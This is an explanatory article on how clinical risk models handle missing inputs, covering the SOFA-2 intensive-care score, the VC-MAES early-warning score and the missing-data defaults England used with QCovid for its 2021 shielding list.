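# Training clinical AI to treat missing data as uncertainty or risk instead of as normal

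## What clinical software can do when an input is missing

Clinical prediction software uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the chance that the patient has a certain disease now, will have a heart attack within ten years, or will die in hospital. Some of these programs are short equations. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from large numbers of past records, and a newer group works from ordinary written language. With all of them, a fact that would improve the estimate is often missing, and the program still has to return something.

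A missing input is a value the software could use but does not have, because nobody measured it, recorded it or asked for it, or because it was lost before reaching the software. Whatever the software uses in its place can change the output a great deal. The most concerning failure is a reassuring error, which rates a patient as safer or less urgent than they are. Missing inputs make this error more likely because most results of most tests are normal, and a normal value is the easiest one to fill in. "Uncertainty engineering" is a convenient label for designing better ways to handle missing inputs, not the name of an established discipline. The work comes mostly from medical statistics and machine learning.

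### How values go missing

Many results are missing from health records because a doctor decided not to order the test. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a paper on the reuse of routine laboratory data, gives two contrasting examples. A doctor who sees no fever has little reason to order C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, and the result would most likely have been normal. A doctor who sees an obvious shingles rash does not order the antibody test either, but that result would most likely have been abnormal. A missing result therefore can't be interpreted without knowing why the test was not ordered.

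Other gaps have little to do with the doctor's judgement. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* describes hospital protocols that require some measurements on admission or around surgery but not others, and tests that doctors order but staff drop or delay because the queue is long or the equipment is unavailable. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* points out that patients who use several health systems leave gaps in each system's records. The remedy depends on why the data is missing. In maternity care, *Can Prenatal Services Learn from Pregnancy Outcomes?* (2026) distinguishes between information that never existed, information that nobody measured and information that nobody documented. A transfer can recover an umbilical cord blood result that is in the delivery hospital's files, but no later data cleaning can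 recreate the result if staff never took the sample.

Clinicians have long dealt with gaps in the record by asking the patient. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics*, published in 2011, covered 1,161 patients in British clinics and found that doctors lacked key information for 15% of them. Of that 15%, 32% had their care delayed or disrupted and 20% faced a risk of harm. In over half of the cases, the doctor relied on the patient for the missing information.

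Conversations, however, don't show what is missing the way an empty box on a form does. A person with a headache may not mention that they take a blood thinner because they see no connection, and the clinician or chatbot may not ask. Sometimes the missing answer is itself a symptom, as in the example Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) give in *Prediction with Missing Data* of a patient whose head injury leaves them unable to report that they take anticoagulants.

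### Three mechanisms of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what the chance of absence depends on. A value is missing completely at random when that chance depends on nothing about the patient. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (2025), Digitale, Franzon and colleagues give the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result. A value is confusingly called missing at random when the chance of absence depends only on information in the record. Their example is an unrecorded height whose absence is explained by the patient's recorded weight and sex. A value is missing not at random when its absence depends on information missing from the record, often the missing value itself. For example, a clinician may not measure lactate, a marker of tissues short of oxygen, because they expect it to be normal.

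The classification helps an analyst judge whether other patients with the same recorded facts are a fair guide to a missing value. They are under the first two mechanisms, but they mislead under the third, because patients with a lactate result are generally sicker than those without one. An analyst can't determine from the data which mechanism applies, because the check requires the missing values. Digitale and colleagues think health-record data are probably missing not at random.

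This is less of a problem for prediction than it sounds. The same team took the records of 886 children on ventilators in intensive care, filled every gap to make a complete dataset, and then deleted values in different amounts and under different mechanisms, producing 300 incomplete copies for each outcome they predicted. The amount of missing data affected the predictions more than the reason it was missing. Carrying the last measurement forward generally worked better than more elaborate methods. That is encouraging for a ward where nurses measure the same things every few hours, but the method can't fill in a blood test that a patient has never had.

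### Four treatments of the same gap

A hypothetical patient has symptoms that might signal a serious disease but hasn't had a blood test that would help assess the risk. The patient's risk of the disease is 30% if the test result would be high and 2% if it would be normal. One in five patients with the same age, symptoms and other recorded facts would test high.

Software can count the missing value as normal. This is the default, which gives 2%, and it can be in place without anyone having chosen it deliberately. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of filling a gap with the most frequent category, which some call the "risk factor absent" approach. Where most patients are well, that category is the healthy one. Long-standing intensive-care scores also count an untested organ as healthy. The 2% is accurate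 for four of every five patients missing the value, but it is too low by a factor of fifteen for the fifth, and the output doesn't show which patients have the wrong estimate.

Alternatively, the software can average over what the value could be. It takes each possible result, weighs the risk under that result by how probable the result is, and adds up:

risk = Σ P(value | known facts) × P(outcome | value, known facts)

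For the invented patient, the average risk is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.076, or 7.6%. Catoire and colleagues call this procedure marginalisation. Multiple imputation approximates it by drawing several plausible values for the missing input and pooling the results. The program must average the risks, because if it fills in the single most probable value, "normal", and computes one risk, the result is 2% again. The software also needs a model of the missing value, which is a practical obstacle. Tsvetanova and colleagues note that many such methods need the original data or considerable computing power at the point of use.

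Another approach uses the fact that the value is missing. Suppose clinicians skip this test mainly in patients who look well, so that only 5% of the untested would have a high result. The sum becomes 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.034, or 3.4%. (This assumes that a high result carries the same 30% risk in tested and untested patients, which real data may contradict.) Models usually do this with a missing indicator, an extra input set to 1 when the value is absent and 0 when it is present, so that they can learn what absence has meant. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two patients. One has a single blood-pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, and the other has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to measure it.

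A missing value can equally be a bad sign. Catoire and colleagues studied 678 people brought to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-energy accidents. The entry for low blood oxygen was missing in 32.7% of those who proved to have severe injuries and in 13.7% of the others. From their counts, 40% of patients with no entry were severely injured, compared with 18% of patients with one. Among patients with an entry, it made almost no difference whether their oxygen was low, so whether the entry was missing was far more informative than the reading itself. Yet Catoire and colleagues had suggested beforehand that staff might skip this measurement in people who looked stable, which would have made its absence reassuring. A plausible explanation for a missing value can therefore be wrong about whether it signals higher or lower risk.

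What the software learns from missing data also holds only while doctors' testing habits stay the same. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, uses the example of cholesterol, which family doctors tend not to measure in people they judge to be at low risk. A model trained on their records learns to associate a missing measurement with a good prognosis. Once doctors know this and change whom they test, that association no longer holds. Groenwold simulated the extreme case with 20,000 artificial patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. When the measurement was unavailable for everybody, the model underestimated the overall risk, giving everybody a risk of about 20%.

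Finally, the software can assume the worst. This precautionary default gives the invented patient a risk of 30%. England's 2021 shielding list took this approach, counting missing entries as risk. The 30% is a decision about which mistake to prefer, expressed as a probability. Unlike the averaged figures, it is not an estimate of anything about untested patients as a group, four-fifths of whom have a risk of 2%.

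In real software, these treatments can overlap. A model can learn from missingness even when every gap is filled with zero, as in the baseline default, if developers filled gaps the same way during training and the model is flexible enough to learn that this zero marks an untested patient. Catoire and colleagues use this result to explain why crude imputation sometimes predicts well. The danger arises when developers train on complete records and a clinic later fills its gaps with normal values. Tsvetanova and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use the same imputation method when building and testing a model that will run with missing inputs. One model can also combine treatments. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* plans to read an unrecorded diagnosis as no diagnosis, add missing indicators for tests such as cholesterol,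 and use multiple imputation for inputs that its authors expect always to have in the clinic.

### From a risk to an action

Whether 2%, 3.4%, 7.6% or 30% makes any difference depends on what the clinic does with the number. Suppose the choice is between a full work-up, with scans and a specialist visit, and sending the patient home. Let *r* be the risk, *C* the cost of a needless work-up and *M* the cost of a miss. A work-up is needless with probability 1 − *r*, so its expected cost is (1 − *r*) × *C*. Going home is a miss with probability *r*, so its expected cost is *r* × *M*. The work-up is the better choice when *r* × *M* exceeds (1 − *r*) × *C*, which rearranges to

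*r* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless work-up, the action threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

When Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) weigh the harm of a missed diagnosis in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, they count only the part that acting would have avoided. In their example, a model for ovarian tumours, they estimate that 95 of 100 women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe harm, but so do 15 of 100 whose cancer is found and treated, which leaves 80 who could have avoided it. They also estimate that 5 of 100 women who have needless surgery are harmed, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* instead counts a miss as four times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20%. Wynants and colleagues insist that no dataset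 contains the right threshold, because it depends on the intervention, the patient's values and even the waiting list. Where specialist appointments are scarce, each needless referral delays someone who needs one.

At a threshold of 5% the four treatments divide as follows.

| Treatment of the missing test | Estimated risk | Work-up at a 5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as normal | 2% | No |
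| Average over possible values | 7.6% | Yes |
| Use the fact that it is missing (test skipped mainly in well patients) | 3.4% | No |
| Assume the worst | 30% | Yes |

Both 7.6% and 3.4% are correct, but for different clinics. If staff skip the test because the patient looks well, 3.4% is the better estimate. If the analyser has broken down and nobody gets the test, the missing result carries no information and 7.6% is right. The baseline default happens to lead to the right action in the first clinic, which may help to explain why it is still used, but in the second it sends home patients who should have had a work-up. Suppose a needless work-up counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as 19. For 1,000 untested patients in the second clinic, sending everyone home misses 76 cases and causes 76 × 19 = 1,444 units of harm, while working everyone up causes 924.

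In the clinic that skips the test in well patients, by contrast, the precautionary default does more harm than sending patients home. Sending 1,000 of them home misses 34 cases, which is as bad as 646 needless work-ups if a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless work-up, the ratio the clinic chose. The default orders 966 needless work-ups, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 28 times as bad. A 5% threshold is already cautious because it accepts 19 false alarms for each case found, so also assuming the worst case in the risk estimate counts the same caution twice.

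### A higher risk and a wider uncertainty

Uncertainty and risk are separate quantities, though people often speak of treating a missing value "as uncertainty" and "as risk" as if the two were the same. The untested patient's 7.6% risk is a weighted average of a possible 30% and a possible 2%, so it is much less settled than the same 7.6% for a second patient who has had every test. Still, if the clinic must choose now between work-up and home, and the loss from each outcome is fixed, it should make the same choice for both patients. Expected loss rises linearly with risk, so it depends only on the average risk, not the spread around it.

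Uncertainty about the model also does not make the patient sicker, though it may be a good reason to distrust the model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built two versions of a model that predicts death after a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. The version built from 500 patients estimated one person's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 58%. Taking the uncertainty into account can even lower the estimate. In another of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over all the risks compatible with the data is 4.7%, which is below his threshold.

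One of the two ways uncertainty changes decisions is through what the patient stands to lose. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated prostate-cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has other serious illnesses, he might find the whole range acceptable, but if he is 40 and healthy, he might find the upper end worrying and ask for more information because he has more to lose. A clinic that wants to be more careful can make that explicit by lowering its decision threshold.

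The other option is to obtain the missing result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out the classic method, which uses two thresholds instead of one. The clinician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and between them does the test and follows its result. For the invented patient, acting at once on the averaged 7.6% risk gives an expected loss of 0.924 units. Testing first leads to a work-up for the one in five with a high result, and 70% of those work-ups prove needless. The rest go home with a 2% risk of a miss, which counts as 19 units. The expected loss is then 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02 × 19, or 0.444 units, so the blood test is worth doing if its burden is less than about half that of a needless work-up. Repeating the test gains nothing for the second patient, whose 7.6% already includes the result.

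The option of testing keeps some value even when the patient would otherwise be sent home. At 3.4%, the same calculation gives 0.646 units without the test and 0.396 with it. The missing value matters if it could move the patient across the threshold, and Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, build their method around a similar question, whether collecting the missing values could change the prediction. A program that returns only a single percentage doesn't show this. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, therefore want medical software that can abstain, declining to give a definite answer and passing the case to a clinician, or that can prompt a request for more laboratory values.

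### How researchers score and train the models

The threshold rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among 100 women whom a calibrated model gives a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 have it. Many studies instead lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. Missing data can make a model's risks inaccurate without lowering its AUROC. In another of Groenwold's simulations, a model was trained on records in which the low-risk patients mostly lacked a measurement, then applied to a population in which everyone had it. Its AUROC was 0.663, the same as that of a model built on complete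 data, but its predicted risks were about ten percentage points too high on average.

A comparison by Catoire and colleagues on the Bordeaux patients calls for similar caution. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing values, which uses the missingness as information, scored 0.165, and multiple imputation scored 0.228. Predicting the overall injury rate of 21.7% for every patient would have scored about 0.170. The separate models barely beat that and multiple imputation did worse, so the comparison is weak evidence for either method.

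The problem takes a different form in language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next words and write replies by repeating that prediction. Their input is prose with no fixed list of fields, so there is no empty cell to fill and no obvious place to attach a missing indicator. If a patient's account never mentions fever, the model may reply as though the patient had none, without any line of code recording that assumption.

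Developers can change this behaviour with further training. In fine-tuning, they continue training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as patient stories with a key fact removed, each paired with a reply that asks for it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a scoring rule rewards or penalises them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. WashU's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* (2026) reports on Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment, a training framework from Washington University in St. Louis that aims to teach clinical AI when to be confident and when to be cautious.

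The scoring rule in such training determines when a model should answer, much as the action threshold determines when a clinician should act. Kompa and colleagues describe a simple version with a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a value α between the two for abstaining. If α is 0.1, answering has a lower expected penalty than abstaining only when the chance of being wrong is below 10%. If abstaining carries the same penalty as a wrong answer, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so training does not encourage the model to abstain.

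## Intensive-care scores that count an untested organ as healthy

The best-known example of the baseline default is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, score, which intensive-care units use to summarise how ill a patient is. It rates six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 for normal function to 4 for severe failure, and adds the ratings for a total between 0 and 24. Each rating uses the worst value from a 24-hour period. The liver rating, for example, depends on bilirubin, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the liver fails.

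Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, trace the score to a consensus meeting in 1994. Its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death. A change of two points or more has since become part of the definition of sepsis, and the European Medicines Agency accepts changes in the score as a measure of benefit in exploratory sepsis trials. A few missing points can therefore affect a diagnosis or the result of a trial.

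### How a missing test becomes zero points

For years researchers had no agreed way to handle gaps in the SOFA score. Molinnus, Beulertz and colleagues (2024), in *Observational study of missing SOFA score data frequency in RCTs*, reviewed 87 randomised trials and found only one that explicitly reported complete scores for the first four days. Some trials averaged the neighbouring values, some carried the last value forward, and others entered a fixed value or dropped the patient.

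For SOFA-2, the 2025 revision of the score, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving 0 points for a value that is missing on the first day. For values missing after that, it recommends carrying the last observation forward, on the grounds that "nonmeasurement suggests stability". These are general recommendations, and the paper says that multiple imputation may be better for research.

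Take a hypothetical patient on the first day in intensive care, scored with SOFA-2.

| Organ system | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Slightly confused (14 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale) | 1 |
| Lungs | Ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen of 210 mmHg | 2 |
| Circulation | Mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg, no drugs to raise it | 1 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL | 1 |
| Clotting | Normal platelet count | 0 |
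| Liver | Bilirubin not measured | 0, by the rule |
| **Total** | | **5** |

If the patient's bilirubin is really 0.8 mg/dL, the liver rating of 0 and the total of 5 are correct, but if it is 8 mg/dL, the liver rating should be 3 and the total 8. Among 337,972 American, Italian and French patients in the study by Ranzani and colleagues, 8.3% of those who scored 5 died in intensive care, compared with 18.1% of those who scored 8. A patient given a 5 without the test could therefore be more than twice as likely to die there as the score suggests.

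The score is a simple sum, so software could easily show the range of possible totals when a test is missing. An untested liver can add 0 to 4 points, so this patient's total is somewhere from 5 to 9. Under the rule it is 5, the same as if the liver test had come back normal.

### Why zero often predicts well

Clinicians tend not to test organs they think are healthy, and death rates are consistent with this. Ranzani and colleagues had total scores for about a million patients, of whom 9.5% died in intensive care. Only 116,481 patients had complete data, and 19.3% of them died. If those patients came from the same million, about 8% of the patients with at least one missing value died. Filling the gaps with values typical of tested patients would therefore make many untested patients look sicker than they were.

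Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) compared counting missing values as normal with estimating them by multiple imputation in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, which covers 29,820 admissions to four intensive-care units in Stockholm. On the first day, the liver rating was missing for 27.7% of admissions and the clotting rating for 14.2%, while the lung and kidney ratings were more than 99% complete. The first-day score predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.81 when missing values were counted as normal, and with a lower AUROC when they were imputed.

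This result applies mainly to organs that matter little to the prediction. The liver and clotting ratings had the most gaps and were also the weakest predictors of death among the six. Over a third of the admissions followed planned surgery, after which there may be little reason to suspect liver failure. In such a group, a wrong zero for the liver would do limited damage to the ranking, even if it badly misrepresented one patient.

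Filling gaps with normal values also worked well on ordinary wards. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun et al., 2024), from Duke University, compared ways of filling gaps in data from 105,198 hospital stays. In 4.7% of the stays, the patient was moved to intensive care or died on the ward within the first week. Every 12 hours, the models predicted whether either would happen in the next 12. The inputs included twelve blood tests. About half the values were missing for the five routine tests, and about 90% for the other seven, such as lactate.

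The team tried filling each gap with the average value, the middle of the normal range, or an estimate based on the patient's other data. They also tried labelling the value "unknown", and ran versions that first carried forward any earlier result. Two of their three models treated each 12-hour block separately, and both ranked patients best when the team carried the last result forward and used a normal value if there was none. The estimates based on other data did worst in all three models.

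The third model, which followed each patient over time, was the most accurate overall. It did best when missing values were marked, either with the "unknown" label or with a code learned during training. Filling in normal values worked better than the other guesses in the simpler models, but it was not the best choice for this one.

A commercial early-warning score called VC-MAES follows the same rule, replacing a missing input with the patient's last value, or with a normal value if there is none. It rates a ward patient's risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death in the next six hours from 0 to 100. It needs the patient's age and five vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, and can use 13 more inputs, mostly blood tests. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on 6,039 stays at a South Korean hospital,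 217 of which included one of these events. Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, which makes the score.

| Data given to the score | Filling method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded data | Last value, then normal | 0.918 |
| Age and vital signs only | Normal values for everything else | 0.896 |
| All recorded data | Random values near the average of tested patients | 0.883 |
| All recorded data | Multiple imputation | 0.827 |

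Losing every blood test thus reduced accuracy less than filling the gaps with plausible but invented results did. Even with only age and vital signs, VC-MAES did better than two older bedside scores, which had AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.722. Sim and colleagues tested only these two levels of data, though, so the results don't show how accuracy changes as tests go missing one by one.

For the third row, the team drew the random values separately for patients who did and did not go on to have an event. This gave the method information about the outcome that no program would have in practice, so it is surprising that it still did worse than filling in normal values. It did worse because the invented results went mostly to patients who were doing well. Lactate, for example, was missing in 83.3% of the stays without an event and 7.4% of those with one. The average score for patients without an event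 rose from 7.7 to 10.6, while the average for patients with an event barely changed.

The high AUROCs may partly reflect the choice of wards. Obstetrics and gynaecology accounted for 64% of the stays but only 10 of the 217 events, so a score can achieve a much higher AUROC by separating young maternity patients from older medical ones.

### Where the reasoning fails

Untested patients are healthier on average, but there are so many of them that they can still include most of the people who become seriously ill. In the Duke data, 60% of the patients who deteriorated had no lactate result. The paper's counts imply that about 3.4% of patients without a result deteriorated, compared with 12.1% of those with one. The SOFA-2 data show the same pattern. About three-quarters of the deaths were among patients with at least one missing value, by the same subtraction as before.

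Whether the default is reasonable also depends on why the result is missing. In the first hours of a stay, the reason is often that the laboratory hasn't finished the test or nobody has had time to take the sample. A score calculated two hours after admission counts every organ with a pending result as healthy, just when staff may be deciding how urgently to treat the patient. Studies that use the worst value from the whole first day don't test this situation. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which covered 64,015 patients in Boston, also left out stays shorter than six hours, including those of patients who died within that time.

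A score of zero is harder to justify when a sample was lost or spoiled. The doctor ordered the test, perhaps because something looked wrong, so the zero doesn't reflect a judgement that the organ is healthy. If anything, the patient resembles those who were tested.

Testing habits differ between hospitals too. The liver rating was missing for 27.7% of admissions in Stockholm but for 58% of patients in Boston, so a missing rating is unlikely to mean the same thing in both cities. The difference may be greater in poorer countries. Hincapié-Osorno, Jaimes and Bouma (2026), in *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, point out that 88.7% of the data behind SOFA-2 came from high-income countries, and describe data completeness as a feature of the health system. SOFA-2 lets staff use a fingertip oxygen reading when they can't do a blood-gas test, but it has no substitute for a bilirubin test.

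A hospital that can afford fewer tests will record lower scores for equally sick patients. If officials then compare its deaths with the number expected from those scores, the hospital will seem to have lost patients it should have saved. Hincapié-Osorno and colleagues warn that comparisons based on SOFA could penalise under-resourced hospitals in this way.

The default is most doubtful for the brain. Staff can't properly assess the consciousness of a sedated patient, so they use the last assessment from before sedation, and SOFA-2 gives 0 points if there isn't one. But a patient may have no earlier assessment because they were so ill that an emergency team had to sedate them at once. In Stockholm the brain rating was the strongest predictor of death among the six, and each extra point raised the odds of death by 60%. A wrong zero for the brain therefore matters much more than one for the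 liver.

In the VC-MAES tests, Sim and colleagues likewise entered every ward patient as fully conscious, both in VC-MAES and in the two older scores, because the South Korean hospital assessed mental status only in intensive care. All three scores would therefore have counted a drowsy or confused ward patient as alert.

### What a good AUROC can hide

The studies above judge the default mainly by AUROC, which barely changes when a small group of patients gets badly wrong risk estimates. Suppose that a simplified score sorts 10,000 patients into two risk levels, and that 400 patients at the low level have a failing organ that the score counts as healthy because the laboratory lost the sample.

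| Patients | Number | Predicted risk of death | Deaths | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 40% |
| Low score, no hidden organ failure | 7,600 | 5% | 304 | 4% |
| Low score, failing organ, sample lost | 400 | 5% | 96 | 24% |

The AUROC is 0.77, the same as for SOFA-2 in Boston. Calibration looks perfect, because 400 of the 8,000 patients with a low score die, matching the predicted 5%. But for the 400 patients with lost samples, the true risk is 24%, almost five times the prediction. Correcting their predicted risk to 24%, and that of the other low scorers to 4%, would raise the AUROC only to 0.79. A developer comparing AUROCs might consider that gain too small to pursue.

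The same problem affects the test that removed all blood results from VC-MAES's input. Replacing abnormal results with normal ones could lower many sick patients' scores but still leave them above the scores of most healthy patients. The AUROC would then fall only slightly, but a ward that raises the alarm at a fixed score would miss more sick patients. Sim and colleagues report only ranking measures for that test, so it is not known whether this happened.

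The main results of these studies don't report how well calibrated the predictions were for patients with missing tests. Sun's and Sim's teams don't report calibration at all. Helleberg's and Ellen's teams report almost perfect calibration overall, but both estimated the risk for each score from the same patients they used to check it, so a good overall match was nearly guaranteed.

The closest evidence concerns missing demographic data rather than untested organs. In Boston, 14.3% of patients had no known race or ethnicity, and 14.1% of them died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% of all patients. Their odds of death were about 1.9 times what their SOFA-2 scores predicted. For the 347 patients whose language was unknown, the odds were about three times the prediction. Even so, the AUROC in both groups was 0.74, only slightly below the overall figure.

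SOFA-2 doesn't use race or language, so these gaps did not change anyone's score. But they suggest that an incomplete record can be a sign of a sicker patient. Ellen and colleagues propose that some patients may have been too ill for staff to complete the paperwork. If the same is true of some missing blood tests, counting them as normal would underestimate those patients' risk.

Researchers could check this with existing data by grouping patients by which tests they are missing and comparing predicted with actual deaths in each group. The check could still miss the 400 patients in the example if most other patients missing the same test were well. To find them, researchers would also need to know why each result was missing.

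## England's 2021 shielding list, which counted missing entries as risk

In February 2021 NHS Digital, which then ran the central data systems of England's health service, estimated people's risk of dying from Covid-19. Where a record lacked certain entries, NHS Digital filled in values that raised the estimate. Some intensive-care scores take the opposite approach and count an untested organ as healthy.

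Officials used the estimates to decide who joined the Shielded Patient List, a register of people they thought most likely to die or become seriously ill from the virus. Everyone on it was advised to "shield", which by then meant staying at home except for exercise and essential trips such as medical appointments. *Witness Statement of Professor Dame Jenny Harries* (Harries, 2024) describes how the list began. In March 2020 Harries, then England's deputy chief medical officer, and other senior clinicians agreed a set of high-risk conditions, such as organ transplants and blood cancers, and NHS Digital searched medical records for them. With additions from general practitioners (GPs) and hospital doctors, the list reached about 2.2 million people. But a list of conditions misses people whose moderate risks add up to a high one, so in May 2020 the chief medical officer commissioned a statistical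 model.

### What QCovid estimated

*Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* (Clift, Coupland and colleagues, 2020) presents the model, QCovid, which was built from the records of 6.08 million adults, 4,384 of whom died of Covid-19 between late January and the end of April 2020. Its inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI, which compares weight with height), a deprivation score based on postcode, and many illnesses and treatments. It estimates the chance that a person will catch the virus and die of it within 97 days, under the conditions of the first wave.

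BMI was missing for 15.0% of these people and ethnicity for 19.2%. Clift and colleagues filled those gaps by multiple imputation, both when they built the model and when they tested it. They treated any illness missing from the record as absent. In the test data, which came from another 2.17 million people, the 2% with the highest predicted risks accounted for 56% of the deaths.

### The values NHS Digital filled in

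When NHS Digital ran QCovid on central records, it replaced missing data with fixed values instead of using multiple imputation. Its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* sets out the rules for choosing these values, and *Shielding*, a GP training module by Hazell, Leach and Dhillon (2021), gives those used for sex and ethnicity.

| Missing entry | Value used | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
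| BMI | 31 | Too high for most people |
| Ethnicity | Black African, the group with the highest risk | Too high for people of other ethnicities |
| Sex | Male, the sex with the higher risk | Too high for women |
| Postcode | Average UK deprivation | Too high or too low |
| An illness | Absent, as in the original model | Too low for people who have it |

Only the first three are precautionary defaults. A person whose kidney disease was missing from the records still counted as having healthy kidneys. Hazell and colleagues warn GPs that the central search could overlook high-risk patients because of missing data.

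The BMI of 31 that NHS Digital describes as the "midpoint" of its population data is halfway between 15 and 47, the limits it set for recorded BMIs. It is higher than a typical BMI, since three-quarters of the people with a recorded BMI in the data behind QCovid were below 30, the usual cut-off for obesity. Death rates in that data also suggest that a missing BMI was, if anything, a good sign. About 38 in every 100,000 people without a recorded BMI died of Covid-19, compared with 92 in every 100,000 with a BMI between 30 and 35. Age may explain part of that gap, because doctors have little reason to weigh healthy young adults, and QCovid takes age into account separately. A BMI of 31 is also not the worst case, because it is too low for someone whose BMI is really 45.

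The defaults were a fixed rule that NHS Digital added when it applied QCovid. The model had not learned them from data, so NHS Digital could have changed 31 to 26 without retraining it. Clift and colleagues found that predicted and actual risks agreed well in the first wave, but they used imputed values instead of these defaults, so their result doesn't show whether the risks were accurate for people with defaults.

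NHS Digital was also cautious about recorded illnesses. To "overestimate rather than underestimate risk", it searched for more diagnosis codes than the researchers had used, according to *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* (2021), its guide to the codes behind the exercise.

### Who crossed the threshold

People qualified for the list if their estimated risk of catching the virus and dying was at least 0.5%, or at least ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. NHS Digital left out anyone a clinician had already removed from the list or assessed as low or medium risk.

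*Covid-19* (Wise, 2021) reported the government's announcement that 1.7 million people would join the list and that 820,000 of them, aged 19 to 69, would get priority for vaccination. The number who joined seems to have been slightly lower. *Quarter of a million under 40s prioritised for vaccination by QCovid*, in the GP magazine Pulse, reported just over 1.5 million by 22 February, of whom 275,000 were under 40.

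Nearly all of those younger people must have qualified through the relative threshold. Of the roughly 842,000 people aged 19 to 39 in the QCovid test data, fewer than 30 had an estimated risk above even 0.24%. A young person's risk can be ten times that of a healthy person of the same age and still be very low.

The relative threshold also made the defaults more influential. Clift and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old Black African man with type 2 diabetes and a BMI of 27.7. His estimated risk is 0.11%, about a fifth of the absolute threshold, but he qualifies because it is 10.84 times that of the comparison man, who is white and has a BMI of 25. An otherwise identical white man whose ethnicity is missing from the record would get the same 10.84 by default, so he would qualify too. Recording his ethnicity would have kept him off the list if it lowered the estimate by as little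 as 8%.

In March 2021 Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* reported that about 430,000 people had at least one default value. NHS Digital acknowledged that the risk might be overestimated for some of them. It is unclear whether all 430,000 were on the shielding list. If they were, they made up about 28% of the people QCovid had added by late February.

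NHS Digital also told Pulse it was "highly unlikely" that a single default alone had put anyone over the threshold. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us how many people were listed unnecessarily. The white man in the example has diabetes as well as a missing ethnicity, so the default alone did not put him on the list, but he might have been left off without it.

There appears to be no published count of people who were on the list only because of a default. *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment, powered by QCOVID®* (Hippisley-Cox, 2021), a summary by one of the model's developers, reports the 1.5 million additions and the 820,000 earlier vaccinations but not this count. According to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in March 2026 that some people had received shielding advice in error while others had wrongly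 gone without it, but this finding was about shielding in general. NHS Digital could have estimated the number by rerunning the model with imputed values and counting how many of the 430,000 fell below both thresholds.

### Earlier vaccination and advice to stay at home

The case for a precautionary default depends on what happens to the people it adds to the list. In this case, they could get a vaccine sooner, but they were also advised to stay at home. NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), a letter to hospital doctors, says that adding people to the list was the easiest way to get them vaccinated earlier. It also acknowledges that some might feel the shielding advice was no longer relevant to them, as infections were falling.

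An unnecessary early vaccination does the recipient very little harm, though while doses are scarce it makes somebody else wait. Unnecessary shielding is more harmful. The new advice ran until 31 March, about six weeks for the people who received the first letters. PoliticsHome reported that people on the list could have medicines delivered and claim statutory sick pay, but sick pay is less than most people earn. In October 2020 Harries had advised against returning to the strictest form of shielding because of its "known negative mental health impact". NHS England also expected that some people would worry when told they were at high risk.

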